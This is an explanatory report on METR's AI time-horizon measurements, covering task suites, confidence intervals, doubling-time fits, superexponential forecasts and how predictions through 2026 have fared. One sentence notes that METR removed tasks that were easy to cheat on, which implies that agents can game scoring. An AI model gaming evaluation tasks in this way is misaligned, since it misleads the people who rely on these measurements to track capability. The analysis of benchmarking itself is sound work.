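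To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit thousands of times on random samples of its data. Each time, it draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for an error that affects all the human completion times in the same direction.

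### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by the time people need to complete them. It does not mean that an agent can work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who already knows which kinds of task an agent is good at can therefore predict its success much better than someone using only the curve.

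METR's tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear goals. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, or any particular share of jobs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The human times come from people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from METR's own code and compared contractors with the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An agent with an 80-minute horizon might therefore have only an even chance of completing a task that an experienced colleague finishes in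 5 minutes. Five issues are too few for a reliable ratio, but METR advises comparing the agents with a new hire or a freelancer.

### Measured horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

METR has revised the suite twice. In January 2026 it released a larger version, TH1.1, with 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on, and some scoring programs had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

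METR also moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The move slightly changed some models' results on the same tasks, but the change of tasks had a larger effect. In November 2026, METR released another version, TH2.

The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press report of METR's November update.

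| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) | |
| o3 | 2025 | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | |
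| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | | 12 hours (5.3–66) | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | | | about one working week |

The choice of task suite can change a model's measured horizon considerably. Between TH1 and TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%. The new figures generally lie within the old intervals, so neither set is clearly wrong, but comparing one model's TH1 figure with another's TH1.1 figure would be a mistake.

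The TH1.1 figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's originals from January, before it corrected a mistake in March in its regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values in the fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. That drop is small compared with the width of its interval, but an error in the method can affect a whole group of models at once.

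METR has limited staff and skips some releases, so its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems. By the time it added Claude Mythos Preview, it had not published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### Saturation in 2026

A test saturates when the best systems succeed so often that their scores no longer distinguish them. On an ordinary test, scores bunch up near the maximum. On METR's test, the confidence interval becomes very wide instead, especially at the upper end, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and this requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the agent can do most of the longest tasks, the data still show that its horizon is above a certain length, but they barely limit how far above.

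This had begun with Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit on TH1 was 4.4 times its central estimate. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 reduced that to 2.3 times, but the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 5.5. Of the 19 software tasks rated above eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, according to Cotra, who works at METR. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as already nearly saturated.

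METR's Joel Becker told Lee that at that level, adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Running each of them six times adds little information, because an agent often succeeds on every run of a task or fails on every run.

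Five tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent can do exactly half of all 16-hour tasks and always fails the other half. If METR picked five such tasks at random, there would be a 37.5% chance that the agent could do at most one of them, making it look much weaker than it is, or at least four, making it look much stronger. METR's curve also uses results from shorter tasks, which reduces the error, but only if success keeps falling with length as the formula assumes.

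Despite the wide intervals, the data show that recent models are much better than those of early 2025. The lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is far above the upper limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a year earlier. But the intervals are too wide to rank the newest models or to measure precisely how far apart they are.

### Longer tasks and the TH2 suite

The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee calculates. Four attempts, the usual number, would cost $32,000, and some would probably fail. Few experienced programmers could spend weeks on a task without leaving their jobs.

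It is also unclear what counts as a single task at that length. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but they can, and often should, divide a month-long software project. Many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and a longer horizon would mean less than before. She doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

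METR released the TH2 suite on 20 November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite still rates tasks by how long they take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite.

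Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer time horizons, but it also makes the results depend more on estimates of how long tasks take humans. If METR's estimates for long tasks were all double the true times, the measured horizons of the strongest models would also be about double what they should be. Running the agents more times could not reveal this error, because it would be in the human times.

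Earlier versions used only tasks that a program could score. The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI. METR's researchers scored these tasks themselves. This brings the tests closer to real research, but human scoring is slower, and experts may disagree about whether open-ended work is any good.

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, roughly three times Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The two figures come from different task suites, so part of the difference may be due to the tasks.

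## How is the time-horizon trend fitted and projected forward?

METR plots each frontier model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about 7 months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026, but only part of that fall comes from faster progress. Several other curves fit recent data about as well as a straight line. Those that keep rising reach a one-month horizon within a year of each other, but their projected dates for much longer horizons differ by years.

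### The regression

Kwa and colleagues fit this equation by ordinary least squares:

log₂ H = α + β × release date

Here H is a model's 50% horizon and β is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/β. For models from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

That interval is narrow given how uncertain each horizon is. METR calculates it by refitting the line to each of the random samples it uses for the models' intervals. A sample with unusually easy tasks raises all the horizons together, which moves the line up but barely changes its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

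An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line. For example, if METR's more skilled contractors took on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of models and dates, which can change the slope more than the sampling of tasks does.

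### Choices that change the doubling time

METR wants the line to describe the frontier, so models that were far behind at release matter little. Of the 33 models with TH1 horizons, 17 were state of the art. METR dates each model by its public announcement. It could no longer run the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it tested the closest models still available and kept the original dates. Only three models on the line date from before 2023, so any error from these substitutions has a large effect on the long-run slope.

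The fitted trend depends most on its start date. In the table below, the first row comes from Kwa and colleagues, the last from Kinniment and colleagues, and the rest from METR's TH1.1 release.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166–240 days |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
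| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 before 2023 | 197 days (6.5 months) | |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1 | 109 days (3.6 months) | |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | |
| November 2026 update | TH1.1 and TH2 | about 3.6 months | |

Starting the fit later gives a faster trend but leaves fewer models to fit. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint of a speed-up was based on six data points. Estimates for a single year are even less stable. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

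The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of years. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who knows the code, are too short for the easier problems. That would make early models' horizons too low and the fitted line too steep.

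Changing the success rate from 50% to 80% makes little difference to the slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80%, compared with 207 at 50%. But METR explains in a note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) that the two estimates are not fully independent. Both come from the same two-parameter curve for each model, so their agreement adds little evidence that the trend is right.

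The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also made growth look slightly too fast, because it lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones (METR, 2026). The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart on TH1.1, so the correction lengthens the doubling time between them by about 5%.

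### How much comes from new models and how much from new tasks

Adding models released later in 2025 cut the long-run doubling time from 207 to 196 days, which makes growth about 6% faster. Leaving out models from before 2023 cut it to 165 days. The new tasks in TH1.1 then cut it to 131 days, which makes growth another 26% faster. The set of models mostly overlapped for this last change.

The new tasks did not change the doubling time measured since 2019. The earliest models kept their TH1 figures, but the new tasks lowered the horizons of models from 2023 and raised those of models from 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 therefore comes from the change of tasks.

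For example, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months apart, are 5.7 doublings apart on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1. About four-fifths of the increase comes from GPT-4's horizon being lower on TH1.1, and the rest from Claude Opus 4.5's being higher.

The human time scale may also exaggerate growth in 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small gain in ability, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, so fits that start in 2023 include this easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain the pace of growth in 2026, when the leading horizons were far above 30 minutes.

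The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two TH1.1 estimates from January, which were 4.3 months for the trend since 2023 and 2.9 months for the trend since 2024. It is therefore not clear evidence of a further speed-up, but it does suggest that fast growth continued. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours by September 2026. That is 2.9 doublings in 10 months, or one every 3.4 months.

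New models probably explain most of that rise, but the change to TH2 could explain some. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If TH2 raised GPT-6 Astra's horizon by the same percentage, the doubling time over those 10 months would be 4.4 months, about the same as in the earlier TH1.1 trend.

### A worked projection

To project the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and a target, then multiplies by the doubling time:

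time needed = log₂ (target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. The table gives the time needed to reach three targets from 16 hours.

| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months | At 4.3 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
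| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 30 months | 49 months |

Starting from May 2026, the time horizon of AI systems would reach one working month around May 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in spring 2028 at the slowest. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in September 2026 is 2.1 doublings short of a working month. Projecting from that point barely changes the fastest estimate, but the slowest becomes late 2027 because the horizon has grown faster than the 7-month doubling trend since spring 2026.

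These dates are for a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is typically about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so reaching one working month at 80% success takes another 2.3 doublings. That adds about 8 months at the fast pace and 16 at the slow one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that the 50% horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Which curves fit the data

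According to METR's page of current measurements, an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. One reason is that the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' average scores have risen roughly linearly with time. Each year's gain in score therefore multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes.

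| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gets steadily longer | Much worse than an exponential up to March 2025 |
| Exponential | Stays constant | Well since 2019, though some recent models lie above it |
| Two joined exponentials | Falls once, around late 2024 | Looks better than a single exponential since 2019 |
| Log-quadratic | Gets steadily shorter | As well as an exponential on TH1.1 |
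| Hyperbolic | Falls to zero at a finite date | Much worse than an exponential up to March 2025 |
| Logistic | Gets longer near a ceiling | Too little data to locate the ceiling |

More recent data don't settle which curve the trend follows. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* jointly estimates the difficulty of every TH1.1 task and the ability of every model. It models ability over time with a straight line (equivalent to exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predict the results about equally well. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate.

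The forecasts differ more. The table gives the average date at which each rising curve reaches a given horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets. The one-month dates are later than those in the worked projection partly because the analysis seems to count a month as about 730 calendar hours rather than 167 working hours.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
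| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

A METR researcher replied that the full data since 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that rises slightly faster. The author then refitted all four curves to the longer record, and they again performed about equally well. But the longer record has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows closely. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data gave almost no information about that date.

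METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data don't show where a ceiling would be. That is a good reason not to forecast with a logistic curve, but there could still be a ceiling. The levelling-off curve fitted the TH1.1 data as well as the other curves did, and it almost never reached a one-month horizon. A slowdown in compute or research could also slow the trend without any earlier sign in the horizons.

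Two joined exponentials describe the kink in the trend, but a forecast from them depends on what caused the kink. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested, mostly in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI's own research is now speeding up progress. If so, the trend could get steeper instead.

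### The argument for superexponential growth

The best-known forecast that the doubling time will keep shrinking comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a team of forecasters published in April 2025. Its timelines model predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version, which extends METR's trend, gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less progress in effective compute than the one before.

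If effective compute grows at a steady rate, each doubling also takes 10% less time, as on the superexponential curve in the first section. When the next doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, the horizon becomes infinite after t₁ ÷ (1 − d) months. With t₁ = 3.6, that is 36 months if d = 0.9 and 72 months if d = 0.95. Over shorter periods the effect is small. With d = 0.9, the horizon goes from 16 hours to a working month in about 11 months, instead of 12 under plain exponential growth, and reaches a working year in 19 months instead of 25.

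*AI 2027* gives two arguments for this shape. The first is that if an AI system were much better than people at tasks of every length, there would be no longest task it could complete, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such a system with finite compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

The second argument is that later doublings may require fewer new skills. Going from a one-minute to a two-minute horizon mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from one month to two depends more on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly throughout a long project, so a system that has learned them for a one-month project may already have most of what it needs for a longer one.

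### titotal's critique and the authors' response

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published by the blogger titotal in June 2025, is the most detailed criticism. It objects that many different curves fit the past data and that little theory or evidence supports the model's choice of curve. The superexponential version also fitted earlier horizons poorly when run backwards. And because t₁ ÷ (1 − d) doesn't contain the current horizon, the model would predict an infinite horizon on the same date whether the current horizon was 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

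The authors agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for their own. They blamed the model's poor backward fit largely on a bug in how it represented AI's contribution to research. Fixing this bug alone made the median date for a superhuman coder 9 months later. After all their corrections and improvements, one author's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

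They also admitted that a widely shared graph showed a simplified curve instead of one from the model, and that the code behind it had a bug. But they still defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than 45% weight.

On the starting horizon, they replied that the ease of each doubling should depend on how capable AI already is. Someone who lowers the current horizon should therefore also lengthen the current doubling time, which moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite later. This makes the model coherent, but the forecast then depends heavily on the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, which the data can barely separate.

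The record since 2019 gives a rough check on the 10% figure. The horizon doubled about 16 times in 7.6 years, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the latest doubling took 3.6 months and each one was 10% shorter than the one before, the 16 doublings would have taken about 12 years. A reduction of 5% per doubling gives 7.3 years, which is much closer. But a trend with no steady acceleration also comes close, if the horizon doubled every 7 months until OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and every 3.6 months afterwards.

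This check relies on horizons from different task suites, and *AI 2027* gives little weight to models older than GPT-3.5. Later work by the same team used a central estimate of 8% per doubling.

### Testing the premises

People don't have infinite horizons on METR's measure, so the infinite-horizon argument applies less directly to it. METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, and an AI system that matched their success rate at every task length would have the same horizon.

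*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI systems with people's success rate at each task length. It argues that this human-relative horizon is probably growing hyperbolically, while METR's is probably growing exponentially. The logistic curves from the previous section show how both could be true. If an AI system and people each have a curve of the form logit p = a − b log₂ t, their success rates are equal where

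log₂ t = (a_AI − a_human) ÷ (b_AI − b_human)

Suppose an AI system does better than people on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. As its slope b approaches the human value, the denominator approaches zero, and the task length at which the AI and people have equal success rates goes to infinity. The system's 50% horizon, 2^(a/b), can still be finite and keep growing exponentially.

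An AI system far better than people could still have an infinite horizon on METR's measure. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of completing some very long task, and an AI system can make 100 independent attempts in the same time, each with the same 2% chance, and recognise a success. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. But real attempts may all fail for the same reason, and it can be hard to tell whether a year-long project has succeeded. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. The authors accept that this is conceivable but expect the acceleration to become noticeable earlier.

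If longer tasks need fewer new skills, their difficulty for AI systems should rise more slowly with each doubling in length. Nguyen and Fithian found this flattening only between 2 and 30 minutes. At longer lengths, difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling, which counts against the skills argument over the range they could measure. But TH1.1 had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months.

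Longer tasks could also be harder to learn. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply when success takes a long time to confirm. A developer can check thousands of one-hour programs in a day, but might wait months to find out whether one long research project was worth doing.

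## How have time-horizon forecasts turned out?

Forecasters who extended the time-horizon trend in 2025 and early 2026 mostly predicted too little growth. The main exception is the graph in *AI 2027*, which was far too high for the end of 2025. Few of these forecasts can be scored exactly, because METR's measurements became less precise and its task suite changed before the results came in.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

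On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at just under 5 hours. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra added a few hours in case growth had sped up.

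Cotra's median forecast implied that time horizons would double every 5.7 months from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, and the 80th percentile implied a doubling every 4.3 months. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published its TH1.1 results, which gave a central estimate of 4.3 months for the doubling time since 2023, the same as Cotra's 80th percentile.

By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if one that long could be measured.

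GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September was at the top of the January range with three months to go. But that figure comes from the TH2 suite. If TH2 raised horizons by 55%, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, the comparable figure would be 26 hours, close to Cotra's median. The March guess may turn out too high, because a horizon of 40 hours in mid-September that doubled every 3.6 months would reach just under 80 hours by the end of December.

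METR's staff made similar forecasts. In late 2025, when the record time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, METR's Nikola Jurkovic informally polled 10 to 12 colleagues. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median of about 22 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May, and GPT-6 Astra passed 32 hours, if TH2 counts. The staff had foreseen that measurements might not be comparable, and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a number comparable enough to settle the question.

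The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a larger survey, which asked about time horizons at 80% success. It puts the best such horizon at 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The median expert's forecast implies a doubling every 7 months, the old long-run pace.

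These medians were probably too low. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was eight times the 1.5-hour record, whereas the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons was usually 4 to 6 for earlier models. If GPT-6 Astra's ratio is between 5 and 8, its 80% horizon is 5 to 8 hours.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, Greenblatt had thought it possible that AI would reach an 8-hour time horizon by that month. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In a later update, Greenblatt noted that the data were consistent with a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days. Greenblatt gave no range for that rate or for the faster 135-day doubling time measured in 2025 up to August.

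GPT-5's horizon on TH1.1 was 3.6 hours. Growth from there at the historical rate would give 13 hours by September 2026, and growth at the 2025 rate would give 28. The measured horizon was 40 hours, so growth did not return to the historical rate. Greenblatt revised his view in 2026, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded the raised expectations too.

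The essay *METR Time Horizons* gave a more explicit forecast in February 2026, with a best guess that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return fully to a 7-month doubling time in 2027. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a 7-month doubling time gives 24 hours in September, while the recent 3.5-month doubling time gives 48. The measured 40 hours is closer to the faster pace. However, a single extra task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 20 hours, and a 7-month doubling time from there gives 40 hours in September, so the slowdown could have started even though it isn't visible yet.

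### The line in AI 2027

The graph in *AI 2027* showed an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, the LessWrong user tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes (95% interval 8 to 65), and doubted that any model would reach eight times that by the end of the year. No model did, and the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

One of the scenario's authors agreed that it was reasonable to judge them by the graph, although it showed a simplified version of their model. In early 2026, they scored themselves against both versions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the graph but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, taken from the middle of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The score against the graph deserves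 more weight because the graph is what the authors showed readers in April 2025.

The central trajectory also reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was 5 to 8 hours in September, even another doubling by December would bring the horizon to only 10 to 16 hours.

The gap is smaller with the 80% horizons used in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which are inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The original *AI 2027* line is about three times as high as these estimates, which put the frontier at 27 hours on 1 September. That is several times the 5 to 8 hours inferred from GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon. The scenario's line is too high by both methods, but how far is very uncertain without a direct measurement.

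The same forecasters later erred in the other direction. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of them shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in using horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. One is that nobody knows what horizon AI would need to automate coding, so even a forecaster who predicted horizons correctly could get the date wrong.

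### A back-test from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and compares the result with what happened next. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 11.4 months later. The first had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, so the projection for the second is:

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(11.4 ÷ doubling time in months)

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave a main estimate of about 7 months for the doubling time of AI time horizons, and warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. Over 11.4 months, a one-hour time horizon would grow to 3.1 hours with a 7-month doubling time, or 7.2 hours with a 4-month doubling time.

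METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 7-month projection falls below this interval, and the 12-hour horizon arrived about 14 months earlier than that projection implied. The 4-month projection was also too low, by a factor of 1.7, but it lies inside the interval. A forecaster without hindsight might have used the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024. This gives 5.4 hours, just above the interval's lower limit.

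Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 1 hour to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 11.4 months is a doubling every 3.2 months. The ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to doubling times of 4.7 and 1.9 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. The doubling time would be as long as 7 months only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were near the top of its interval and Claude Opus 4.6's were near the bottom. That is unlikely, because unusually easy or hard tasks tend to move both estimates in the same direction.

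Record time horizons rise in steps, as does the size of the largest data centres, so the result depends on where the test ends. The table shows the same calculation for two other models.

| Final model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7-month trend | 4-month trend | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
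| GPT-6 Astra | about 19 | 7 hours | 27 hours | about 40 hours (on TH2) |

The 7-month trend is too low every time, by a factor that grows from 2 to 6. The 4-month trend is nearly right for Claude Opus 4.5 but too low by a factor of about 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The change of task suite could explain that gap.

### Why the scores are uncertain

METR revises its time-horizon estimates after publishing them, so a forecast can look better or worse depending on when someone scores it. METR first gave o3 a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. The current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives about 1 hour 50 minutes, and TH1.1 gives 2 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12 within two weeks.

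Someone who projects from a TH1 horizon and checks the projection against a TH1.1 horizon would count the effect of the new tasks as progress. The back-test avoids this for the two Claude models by using TH1.1 for both the starting horizon and the outcome, but a forecaster in March 2025 couldn't have done so.

The record also has gaps and delays. METR skips some releases, so the best public model at a given date may be missing. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR didn't publish its horizon until 4 February 2026. The answer to a question about the best horizon "at the end of 2025" could therefore have changed five weeks into 2026.

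Wide uncertainty intervals around measured time horizons make a narrow forecast hard to refute. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contains Cotra's entire range of 15 to 40 hours. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a further factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time. Forecasts of the doubling time are therefore easier to score than forecasts of the horizon in hours.

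### Do the misses lean one way?

| Date | Forecast | Stated range | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* graph: 4 hours at 80% by end of 2025 | Single line | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Too high |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* central trajectory: 120 hours at 80% by end of 2026 | Single trajectory | Perhaps 5–8 hours in September | Too high |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt: possible return to 210-day doubling (13 hours by September 2026) | None | About 40 hours | Too low |
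| Late 2025 | METR staff: about 22 hours by end of 2026 | 68% above 16 hours, 29% above 32 | About 40 hours in September | Probably too low |
| January 2026 | Cotra: 24 hours by end of 2026 | 15–40 hours | About 40 hours in September | Probably too low |
| February 2026 | *METR Time Horizons*: slowdown in 2026 or 2027 | None | None visible by September | Open |
| March 2026 | Cotra: over 100 hours by end of 2026 | None | About 40 hours in September | Possibly too high |
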